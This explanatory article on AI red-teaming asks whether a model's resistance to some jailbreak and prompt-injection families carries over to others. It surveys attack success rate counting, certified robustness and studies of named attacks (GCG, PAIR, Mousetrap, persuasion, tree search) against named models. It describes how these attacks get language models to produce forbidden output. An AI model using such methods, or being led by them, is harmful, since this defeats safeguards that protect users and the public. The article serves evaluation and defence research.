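# Does testing an AI system against some attacks show that it resists others?

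## What does a red-team result claim, and how far can the claim be stretched?

Red teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its developer or an evaluator, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The red team may consist of people or of programs that generate attacks automatically. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, red-team their new models and publish some of the results in a "system card", a technical document released with the model. Red teams traditionally produced examples of successful attacks, and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Increasingly they produce a number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the forbidden result. A low rate is harder to interpret than a successful attack, because most of the attempts behind it failed, and an attempt can fail for reasons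 that would not stop the next one.

Most of the published figures concern two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or a document, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of its user. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the indirect form, and uses "direct injection" for a user who types the overriding instructions. Developers defend against both kinds of attack by training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs, or running a classifier over its outputs.

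An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), as summarised by VentureBeat, show how much the rate can depend on the threat model. A prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, where the model operates a computer through its windows and buttons, the same attack succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts. By the 200th attempt, the breach rate in that interface was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

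### The counting rule

Suppose a red team tries ten different attacks on each of ten forbidden requests, and twelve of the hundred attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 12%. If the twelve successes fall on six of the ten requests, the rate per request is 60%, provided the team counts a request as a success when at least one attack on it works. If the most effective single attack worked on three requests, a paper introducing that attack could report 30%. All three figures are correct, and researchers call each of them the attack success rate.

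Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, traced a published ranking of attacks to this ambiguity. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat for their own attack, which samples a model's answers under many different output settings. They reported 31% for GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an established automated search for strings of characters that weaken a model's refusals. But they drew 392 answers per request for their own attack and kept the best, while drawing only one for GCG. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% when p is 1% and K is 392. Repetition alone can therefore produce a success rate as high as a sophisticated attack's. When Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B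 Chat 50 times each, with randomness set high, they got at least one success on 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% on the same model for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, though it used a different judge of success.

The formula is only a guide, because real attempts do not all have the same chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after a hundred. The shortfall suggests that attacks succeed quickly against some targets and rarely against others. In practice, testers have to run the hundred attempts, because they cannot compute that rate from the one-attempt rate.

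The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, is a further source of variation. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave a success rate of 100% when the check looked only for phrases of refusal, and 50% when a language model scored the answers on a stricter scale. An informal reading by hand put it at 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

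TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their worked example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, the judge is 80% accurate on each, and yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different mistakes on the two. For a safety claim the worrying error is a low TPR. A judge that misses half of the real successes, and makes no other mistake, halves the reported rate.

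Developers do not share a counting rule either. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, some of them at 1, 10 and 100 attempts or at 1 and 200. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, on known attacks in one setting. Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta reported results on one public benchmark. Comparisons of these results therefore reflect the developers' reporting practices as much as their models.

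### Four inferences

Taken strictly, a red-team result is a description of the past. Certain attempts, on one version of a system in one configuration, succeeded so often under one counting rule and one judge. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to the survival rate among the patients in a clinical trial, which is a fact about those patients. A doctor who prescribes the treatment relies on something further, an inference to patients who were not in the trial. People who rely on red-team results make inferences of the same sort, and there are at least four of them, each harder to support than the one before:

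1. The same attack will fail again.
2. Other attacks of the same family will fail. (An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same method, such as encoding a request, persuasion, or automated search.)
3. Attacks from families that nobody tested will fail.
4. An attacker who adapts to the defence will fail.

Resisting an attack once doesn't guarantee that a model will resist even the same attack again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request at first may comply with the identical request on the fifth try. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* makes this point about models running at an ordinary setting of randomness.

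Using results from the tested attacks in a family to predict results for the rest is a sampling problem. Statistical methods handle it well if the tested attacks resemble a random sample of the family, but often they don't. Rawat and colleagues observe that most red-teaming work takes its forbidden requests from a single public collection, AdvBench, and often uses as few as 50 of them, and that simply rephrasing requests can raise the attack success rate.

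The sampling argument doesn't apply to an untested family of attacks. Adding more adults to an adults-only trial gives a more precise estimate of the treatment's effect on adults, but no direct evidence about children. Similarly, testing ten thousand more encoded requests reduces the uncertainty about encoded requests. To conclude anything about persuasion, we need some reason to think that the safeguard stops both for the same cause. The company that deploys a model depends on this cross-family inference more than on the previous two, because it can't choose which family its attackers will use.

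Whether a red-team result holds against an adaptive attacker limits every other inference drawn from it. An adaptive attacker redesigns or optimises an attack against the particular defence in place, whereas a static attack is fixed in advance. A model could resist static attacks from every known family and still fall to an attacker who has studied its filter for a week, so a good result across families of static attacks is evidence about attackers who have not yet studied the defence closely. Adaptive testing does not settle whether resistance to some families extends to others, either. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an adaptive adversary who combined several known techniques succeeded 1% of the time, and calls this a meaningful risk, which seems right. But that adversary used only techniques from known families, so the result does not show how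 well the system would resist a new one.

Headlines tend to go straight from describing a result to the inferences that are hardest to support. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on that result, but also gives a nonzero rate for the model on a more general injection test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces a passage with the figures: attackers succeeded on 0.2% of first attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Against the best model from another developer, they succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15. Opus 5 was clearly the more robust model on that benchmark, but "solved" also covers attacks that the benchmark did not contain.

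### Where one family ends and another begins

The cross-family inference presupposes that attacks come in families with edges. Researchers draw the edges, and they draw them differently.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, re-implemented 30 published jailbreaks and gave each of them two labels. One label is for the search, or how the attack arrives at the message it sends:

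- *single-pass* attacks construct one message and send it;
- *sampling* attacks generate many random variants and keep one that works;
- *stateful* attacks vary the message according to their own records, without using the target's answers;
- *victim-in-the-loop* attacks query the target repeatedly and revise the message in the light of what comes back.

The other label describes the carrier, which is how the message packages the forbidden request. The message may paraphrase the request, set it inside a story or a role, write it as code or another formal structure, disguise it so that the model has to reconstruct it, or combine several of these.

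Four types of search and five types of carrier make 20 possible combinations. According to their published labels, the 30 attacks cover 12 of them. Sixteen attacks are single-pass, and 22 use either a story or a disguise. No attack is labeled both victim-in-the-loop and formal, so a developer who ran all 30 would still have no direct evidence about how their system handles an iterative search that writes its requests as code. The total of 30 is also partly a matter of convention, since it counts two variants of four methods separately.

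The choice of axis changes what counts as a new family. PAIR refines a story-like message by querying the target, while DeepInception sends one such message and stops, so they belong to the same family when attacks are classified by carrier but not when they are classified by search. This matters when a developer holds out a family, keeping it out of a defence's design and training and using it only for testing. If the developer holds out victim-in-the-loop attacks, PAIR goes into the test but DeepInception stays in the training material, so the defence is tested on a familiar kind of story. If the developer holds out stories and roles, both attacks go into the test. The developer could truthfully report in either case that the defence resisted an unseen family, but the second result would show more. Fang and colleagues warn that a single robustness score can hide large pockets of vulnerability.

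Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, drew a larger map and used it to audit public benchmarks, the fixed sets of test cases on which researchers compare models. They had a language model extract attacks from 932 papers, merged 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks, and built a list of 507 entries, of which 430 are types of attack and 77 are methods of generating attacks. For 106 of the entries they had no paper and added them from general security reasoning. They then arranged the whole list in a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's targets: forbidden output, control of the system's tools, private information, and disruption of the service. Its six columns are techniques, which they define by the layer of defence that an attack gets round:

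| Technique | What the attack gets round |
|---|---|
| Instructional | the model's ranking of whose instructions come first |
| Persuasion and deception | the training that makes it refuse |
| Obfuscation | filters on the input |
| Cross-modal | safety measures that work only on text |
| Indirect injection | the line between trusted and outside material |
| Model internals | protections in the model's architecture |

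The three main benchmarks in the audit (HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo) cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%, and two of those only partly. Three further benchmarks add no cells. Nothing in the audited set tests service disruption by any technique, or model internals against any target. But weighting the cells by their number of entries raises coverage to about 80%, because the benchmarks cluster where researchers have published most.

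Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, arguing that the number of entries measures research attention, not danger. That is a fair objection to the 80%, but a plain count of cells is also arbitrary because it treats every cell as equally important to everyone. A company whose customers can only type into a text box can ignore much of the model-internals column, since those attacks largely require access to the model itself. Service disruption still matters to that company if it pays for every word the model generates. A useful coverage figure would weight the cells by the company's own threat model, and neither percentage does so.

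Coverage of a cell is also a generous notion. HarmBench runs 18 attack methods, and the four cells that it covers hold 364 entries between them, so a tick in a cell still leaves the inference from tested attacks to the rest of the family. The map has holes of its own. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test the theft of information through planted instructions, and the list of 507 has no entry in that cell. (The same two benchmarks share a second cell as well, which contradicts the paper's statement that the three have no overlap. The separation is between HarmBench and the other two.)

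Attacks don't always fit clearly into one cell of this grid. GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers. It is on the list as a method of generating attacks, but in the grid it comes under obfuscation because of what its output looks like. When Iyer and colleagues had a second language model reclassify 200 attacks, it agreed with the first about the target (what the attacker is after) in 94.5% of cases, but about the exact cell in only 80.5%. The disagreements were mostly about technique (how the attack works), which is the closest thing in the grid to a family.

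### Test results and certificates

Vendors' documents sometimes put test results next to certificates. A test result is a record of attempts, with the limits described above. The word "certificate" has two unrelated senses. One is a product certificate, a formal statement by an authorised body that a product met stated requirements in a stated configuration, as under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of information technology. The evidence for such a statement usually includes tests and shares their limits. The certificate adds a written list of requirements and a body accountable for the judgement.

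A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated set can change a model's output. The standard example is a proof that no change to an image's pixels below a certain size will change the label a classifier gives it. Such a proof covers every attack in the set, including those nobody has tried, which testing cannot do. It does not cover attacks outside the set, and someone must be able to define the set exactly. That is easy for small pixel changes, but nobody has an equally exact description of all the persuasive messages a person might send to a chatbot.

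## When does robustness to one attack class provably imply robustness to another?

Robustness to attack class A implies robustness to class B if every attack in B also belongs to A. If no attack in A can change a model's output, then no attack in B can either. A class here is an exactly defined set of attacks, unlike an attack family, whose boundaries depend on who draws them. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) puts the argument in terms of risk. It describes a class by giving, for each input x, the set N(x) of altered inputs that an attacker may submit in its place. A model's adversarial risk is its average loss when the attacker always picks the input in N(x) that causes the highest loss. Since A's set contains B's for every x, the highest loss in B's set can't exceed the highest in A's, so the risk for B is at most the risk for A.

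The argument depends on a premise about every attack in A, which a test result does not establish. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a model that reads handwritten digits to resist three classes of small pixel changes. For two of the classes, the model seemed to resist attacks that follow its gradient, the direction in which small changes raise its error fastest, but its accuracy was only 52% against attacks that don't use the gradient. Both kinds of attack stayed within the same size limits, so they belonged to the same classes and differed only in their search method.

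### Three ways to measure a change

To a computer, a colour image of 32×32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary image file is 1/255. An attacker's change to the image is another list of 3,072 numbers, and researchers limit its size in one of three ways:

- the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the individual changes;
- the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance;
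- the L-infinity norm is the largest individual change.

The norm determines which changes an attacker can make. Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the attacker can alter every number in the image, but none by more than eight of the 255 steps between black and white. Under an L1 limit of 1, the attacker can change one number from black to white or spread the same total change across many numbers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an L2 change of size 1 could alter one pixel by 255 steps, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8.

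Randomised smoothing, the method in their title, produces L2 certificates for networks of any design. It takes an ordinary classifier, adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. The smoothed classifier is this vote. A small deliberate change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can only slightly shift the vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, then no change with an L2 size below

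R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, a winner at 84% and a runner-up at 16%, R is about 0.5. Because the probabilities have to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the certificate holds with very high probability and not with certainty.

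Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the network inside the vote, which is why their method works on large networks. They also proved that the method can't guarantee resistance to changes larger than R without further assumptions, because for any such change, some network with the same vote probabilities would change its label. The actual network may well resist larger changes, but the vote probabilities aren't enough to prove it.

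### Converting a certificate

Suppose a 32×32 colour image has a certified L2 radius of 0.5. An attacker with an L-infinity limit of t makes the largest possible L2 change by moving all 3,072 pixel values by t, which gives an L2 size of t × √3072, or about 55.4t. The certificate therefore covers L-infinity changes up to 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255. Researchers usually test such images at 8/255, which would require a certified L2 radius of about 1.74. A change's L2 size is never larger than its L1 size, so the same certificate also covers every L1 change up to 0.5.

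Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. For an image of d numbers, an Lp certificate of radius r covers Lq changes up to r when q is smaller than p, and up to d^(1/q − 1/p) × r when q is larger. In the second case, the covered radius shrinks as the image gets larger. A photograph of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so an L2 radius of 0.5 covers L-infinity changes only up to about 0.33/255, which is less than brightening every pixel by a single step. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers were correct and certified on 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and on 12% at a radius of 3. Covering L-infinity changes of 8/255 on photographs of this size would take an L2 radius of about 12.

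*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) shows the same gap. It reports an L2 certificate for a network intrusion detector built on a language model, and converts that certificate to cover small L-infinity changes. After the conversion, the detector was both correct and certified on 65% of samples in one dataset. The paper warns against describing such figures as full coverage, and against extrapolating from successful tests to attacks outside the certified set.

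No conversion extends a certificate for small pixel changes to rotations. Rotating a picture by a few degrees moves its edges across the pixel grid, which changes many pixel values a lot, although a person sees the same picture. The certificate is therefore no evidence about whether the label will stay the same.

Even inside the set, as Cullen and colleagues point out, a certificate guarantees that a label is stable but not that it is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label would be certified on all of them. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified with the wrong label.

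### Early experiments on images

The inclusion argument does not apply when neither attack class contains the other, so researchers have had to run experiments. The early experiments used adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks against the model as it trains and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly.

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 of ImageNet's categories. They trained each network against one of five types of attack: L1 changes, L2 changes, L-infinity changes, elastic deformations that warp the picture, and changes to its compressed JPEG form. They then tested every network against 32 attacks, which covered the five types at a range of sizes. Training against large elastic deformations generally raised accuracy against them and lowered it against all other attacks.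 Compared with L-infinity training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against the other types.

The same group ran a larger study. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models and tested them against eight attacks, including new ones that simulate fog and snow. For each attack they added up a model's accuracy at six sizes of distortion, divided by the best accuracy that training against that very attack had achieved at each size, also added up, and multiplied by 100. They then averaged the scores for six attacks other than L2 and L-infinity. Some of the results for L-infinity training were:

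| Largest change used in training (steps of 1/255) | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score against L-infinity | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness carried over, since every trained model in the table did better against the six other attacks than the untrained one. But from 8 to 16 steps, the L-infinity score went up while the average for the other attacks went down. A developer who tested only against L-infinity would have picked the model trained at 16 steps, which was worse against the other attacks and on unaltered images. L2 training did better, with an average of up to 50.7. Training against both L2 and L-infinity raised the average to 50.9 but took twice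 the computation.

Robustness can also seem to transfer because of the range of attack sizes tested. One model trained against L2 changes seemed to resist small elastic deformations but failed against larger ones. A red team that tested only the small ones would have reported that robustness transferred.

*Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders, 2020) found that training on elastically deformed images also improved accuracy against adversarial pixel changes, which seems to contradict Kang and colleagues' result. But Gulshad and colleagues deformed the images at random, whereas Kang and colleagues searched for the deformation that did the most damage. Because they trained on different kinds of elastic deformation, we can't conclude much about elastic deformations in general from either result.

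### Robustness to two classes can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, no training method can make a model robust to every attack class at once.

Their data have two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with a fixed probability of at least one half, and d weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean +η for one label and −η for the other, where η = α/√d for some constant α. If d is 10,000 and α is 2, then η is 0.02, so a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but their sum identifies it about 98% of the time.

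The L-infinity attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.04 in this example. That is too little to reverse the strong feature but enough to make all the weak features look as if they came from the opposite label. The L1 attacker may make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2. That is exactly enough to flip the strong feature between +1 and −1, but it hardly affects the sum of the weak features, which is about 200 in size on average.

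Robustness to one attack conflicts with robustness to the other because the two attackers can produce inputs with exactly the same distribution but opposite labels. When the L-infinity attacker alters an input labelled +1, the strong feature still points towards +1 but the weak features now point towards −1. When the L1 attacker alters an input labelled −1, the strong feature now points towards +1 but the weak features still point towards −1. Any change to a classifier that lowers its error rate on one set of altered inputs therefore raises it equally on the other. Averaged over the two attacks, its error rate is at least 50%, which is what it would get by ignoring the input.

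Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for L-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts. If the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions, the average error is at least 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

These theorems depend on the made-up data and on the sizes of the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten categories, they found a milder conflict. A model trained only against L-infinity changes was 71.0% accurate against them, but 16.4% accurate when the attacker could choose between L-infinity and L1 changes. Training against whichever attack was worse for each image raised the second figure to 61.1%. Judging by models trained against a single attack, the highest it could have reached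 was 66.2%. Training against both classes therefore left accuracy about five percentage points below that ceiling, whereas the model trained only against L-infinity lost more than fifty points when the attacker could also use L1 changes.

### A bound for unforeseen attacks

The theorems on conflicting classes show that transfer can fail. Dai and colleagues looked for conditions under which it succeeds. They take a model trained against a class S and ask how much worse it can do against a larger class T. They treat the model as a feature extractor h, which turns the input into a list of internal measurements, followed by a final classifier. The variation V(h, T) is the greatest distance between the features of any two versions of an input that T allows, averaged over inputs. Their bound is

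risk under T − risk under S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T),

where ρ and σ limit how quickly the loss and the final classifier can respond to a change in what they receive. In words, attacks that barely move the model's features can't do much extra damage.

A developer can't compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an "expansion function", which limits the variation under T based on the variation under S, for every feature extractor the training could produce. If such a function exists, a developer can reduce the risk from T by keeping the features steady under S. They proved that it exists when h is linear, its sensitivity differs between directions by no more than a fixed factor, and the attack classes are defined by norms. It doesn't generally exist when S contains only unaltered inputs, because the variation under S is then zero for every model, however much the model's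 features vary under T.

The question remains open for real neural networks. Dai and colleagues measured variation on 315 saved models for each training class and found a simple linear bound that held for all of them, but only for L2 and L-infinity changes. They acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may predict actual loss poorly.

Their experiments show how much depends on T. One CIFAR-10 model, trained against L2 changes, was 66.7% accurate against them. Accuracy was 66.5% when the attacker could also recolour the image, but 0.8% when the attacker could warp it instead of recolouring it. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the L2 result alone. Penalising variation during training raised the 0.8% to 34.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.5% to 85.2%. That is a large improvement, but the model is hardly robust to warping, since it still fails on most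 warped images.

### Certificates for several classes at once

A more direct approach is to certify several classes on the same model. Certificates for A and B together cover every attack that belongs to either. Well-chosen classes can also cover others without separate certificates. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) proves that guarantees for L1 and L-infinity give a guarantee for every norm in between. One model must hold both certificates because, as Tramèr and Boneh note, combining two classifiers, each robust to one class, may produce a system that is robust to neither.

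Robustness to A and B separately also doesn't imply robustness to an attacker who combines them. Tramèr and Boneh tested this with attacks that mix a weaker L-infinity change with a smaller rotation and shift. On CIFAR-10, a model trained against both was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one or the other, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L-infinity with L1 changes made much less difference, and they proved that it makes no difference for linear classifiers.

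Recent work has extended the range of certificates, but no single certificate yet covers every attack. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) introduced a way to train networks for L1, L2 and L-infinity certificates together. In most cases, it improved on other multi-norm methods in union accuracy, the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and certified under all three norms. The reported gains were 20% on handwritten digits and 8% on CIFAR-10. It also improved certified robustness to geometric changes compared with training on a single norm.

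*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) presents a version of randomised smoothing that can add stronger noise to some parts of the input than to others. The method improved certified robustness under several types of noise. Laplace noise gave the best trade-off against L1 changes, and Gaussian noise gave the best against L-infinity changes. "Universal" in the title refers to the range of settings in which the method works, so a buyer would still need to ask which norm and radius a particular certificate covers.

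### Why text is harder

Certificates exist for text, but they need a different measure of change because words are not quantities. One option is to count the entries that differ. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) extended smoothing to attackers who may alter a limited number of entries in a discrete input, although it tested the method on images and molecules. Cullen and colleagues point to certificates based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. Norms can also be applied to text, and the work on multi-norm training includes a test with BERT, an early language model, on short film reviews. But the norm has to limit changes to the numbers that represent words inside the model, and a small change in those numbers may not correspond to any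 sentence a person could type.

Edit distance suits attacks that misspell a few words to get past a spam filter, but it suits most jailbreaks badly. Twelve replacements can turn any twelve-word message into any other, so a filter with a certificate of radius 12 around a twelve-word request would have to treat all twelve-word messages alike, which would make it useless. Much smaller radii have the same problem, because "how do I prevent a fire" and "how do I start a fire" differ by one word. Researchers working with images can choose a limit small enough that the right label almost never changes, but a limit for text that is wide enough to include a persuasive rewrite also includes messages that deserve a different response.

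An attack on a chatbot often has no original message to measure from, either. An attack on an image classifier starts with a particular image, and the certificate covers that image's neighbourhood. Someone trying to persuade a chatbot can write a new message from scratch, and it counts as an attack because of what they ask for. Most certificates also concern a classifier's label, while a chatbot can comply with a forbidden request in many wordings. A certificate is more practical for a filter that labels messages as harmful or harmless than for the chatbot behind it.

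Some exact guarantees are simple to obtain for such a filter. Suppose it checks each message in full, then with the last token (a word or a piece of one) removed, then the last two, and so on up to twenty, and blocks the message if any version looks harmful. If the filter recognises a particular request as harmful, an attacker cannot get that request through by adding up to twenty tokens at the end, because one of the versions checked is the request itself. A defence known as erase-and-check is based on this idea. The guarantee covers every ending of up to twenty tokens, including meaningless strings found by automated search, but the filter has to run extra checks and has more chances to block a harmless message by mistake. The guarantee does not cover rewriting the request as a story that the filter no longer recognises as harmful.

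## Do language models that resist one attack family resist the others?

Mathematical guarantees cover only a small part of what an attacker might send to a chatbot, so researchers have to measure whether resistance to one attack family carries over to others. The most direct way is to run many attacks against the same models and score every answer the same way. Two large studies from 2026 did this, and in both, some models resisted one family almost completely but did much worse against another. The evidence that resistance does carry over comes mainly from defences that respond to the harmful request or answer, whatever wording the attacker puts around it.

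### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues ran their 30 re-implemented jailbreaks against ten models, using requests from AdvBench and having GPT-4o judge the results. The average success rate across the attacks was 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o, 71.4% on Qwen3-14B, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Each of the 30 attacks succeeded on at least half of the requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest of these models, so a red team could have tried any one of them, whatever its family, and correctly concluded that the model was easy to break.

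The stronger models were far less consistent. GPT-5.1 resisted six attacks completely, but two others succeeded on 94% and 90% of requests. GPT-OSS-120B resisted 15 attacks completely, and only five succeeded on at least 20% of requests. But Mousetrap succeeded on 82% and RTS-Attack on 51.1%, while the other 28 attacks averaged about 5%. A red team that picked five of the 30 attacks at random would have missed both Mousetrap and RTS-Attack 69% of the time, and would then probably have reported that the model was very robust.

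Success rates also varied between attacks, with some averaging about 35% across the ten models and others more than 80%. Whole families differed less. Among the search methods, victim-in-the-loop attacks, which revise the message based on the model's answers, had the highest average success rate (60.3%) and stateful attacks had the lowest (49.4%). Among the carriers, formal structures such as code averaged 66.0% and paraphrases 39.3%.

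But these averages are of little use for predicting what a given family will do to a given model. On GPT-4, victim-in-the-loop attacks succeeded more often than random sampling, by 71.5% to 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order was reversed, with 26.8% for victim-in-the-loop attacks and 50.9% for sampling. Formal carriers succeeded on 65.2% of requests to GPT-5.1, almost exactly their average over all ten models, so whatever made GPT-5.1 more robust in general did nothing visible against requests written as code. On GPT-OSS-120B the same carriers succeeded 2.1% of the time. (Only three of the 30 attacks use a formal carrier, so these particular averages rest on little.)

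Even when two attacks had the same labels, a model that resisted one didn't reliably resist the other. Mousetrap and an attack called JAIL-CON-CIT both generate random variants and disguise the request. Against GPT-OSS-120B, Mousetrap succeeded on 82% of requests and JAIL-CON-CIT on none. Yet JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1 and on every request to Qwen3-14B. Mousetrap may have worked better on GPT-OSS-120B because it was designed to fool reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and GPT-OSS-120B is one.

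Fang and colleagues ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, so some attacks used far more computation per request than others. Any comparison of the search methods therefore partly reflects how much computation each attack used.

Second, a low success rate can reflect a poor copy of the attack. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built from the paper alone, which averaged 66.5%, with versions built with access to the original code, which averaged 86.3%. For one attack, the difference was almost 49 percentage points. The 30 attacks in the main study usually came close to their published rates, with an average gap of 5.7 points. Still, a red team that re-creates an attack from its description and sees it fail should check the copy before concluding that the model resists the attack.

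The third problem is that the collection probably over-represents attacks that work on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For 28 of the 30 attacks, the published result that Fang and colleagues tried to reproduce was on one of those two models, and researchers seldom publish attacks that fail. This selection may partly explain the gap between GPT-4o and the newer models.

### Four families on three Anthropic models

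*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested fewer attack families on newer models, with many more requests. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It used 7,826 forbidden requests in ten categories of harm, divided into 55 subcategories. The attacker was an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and it had access only to the text that the target returned.

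The four families were:

- tree search, in which the attacking model grows a tree of candidate messages, scores the target's answers and prunes the weak branches;
- iterative refinement, in which it rewrites one message repeatedly in response to refusals;
- persuasion, in which it reframes the request once and gets no feedback;
- static obfuscation, which applies six fixed templates, including encodings, ciphers and a well-known style of role-play.

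A fast scorer flagged apparent successes during the attack, and five models from five different companies then re-judged each one. Franco counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated the answer harmful.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| Iterative refinement | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | not run |
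| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Static obfuscation | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |

The rows define an attempt differently. An attempt at tree search is a whole search with many messages, while an attempt at static obfuscation is one template applied to one request. There were six templates, so each request had six chances to succeed. If all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, the templates succeeded on 1.0% of requests, which is the highest possible rate, compared with 8.52% for tree search. The gap is smaller per request but still large. A developer who had tested Opus 4.8 only with static templates would have seen almost no failures and would have badly underestimated what an automated search could do.

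Fable 5.1 was much less resistant to persuasion than Fable 5. Persuasion worked on 33 requests to Fable 5 and 597 requests to Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5.1, a single reframed message did almost as well as a full tree search. Yet the new version improved in other respects. Under tree search, the success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Either the old persuasion result or the new child-safety result would have been misleading as a guide to Fable 5.1 as a whole.

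The three models also had different weak subjects. On the two attack families that all three faced, attempts to get help with exploit development succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. Fable 5.1's worst subcategory was psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5 was the most robust overall but the worst of the three on misinformation, where 21.7% succeeded. An attack's success can depend heavily on what the attacker asks for, so a result for one family may not hold for every subject.

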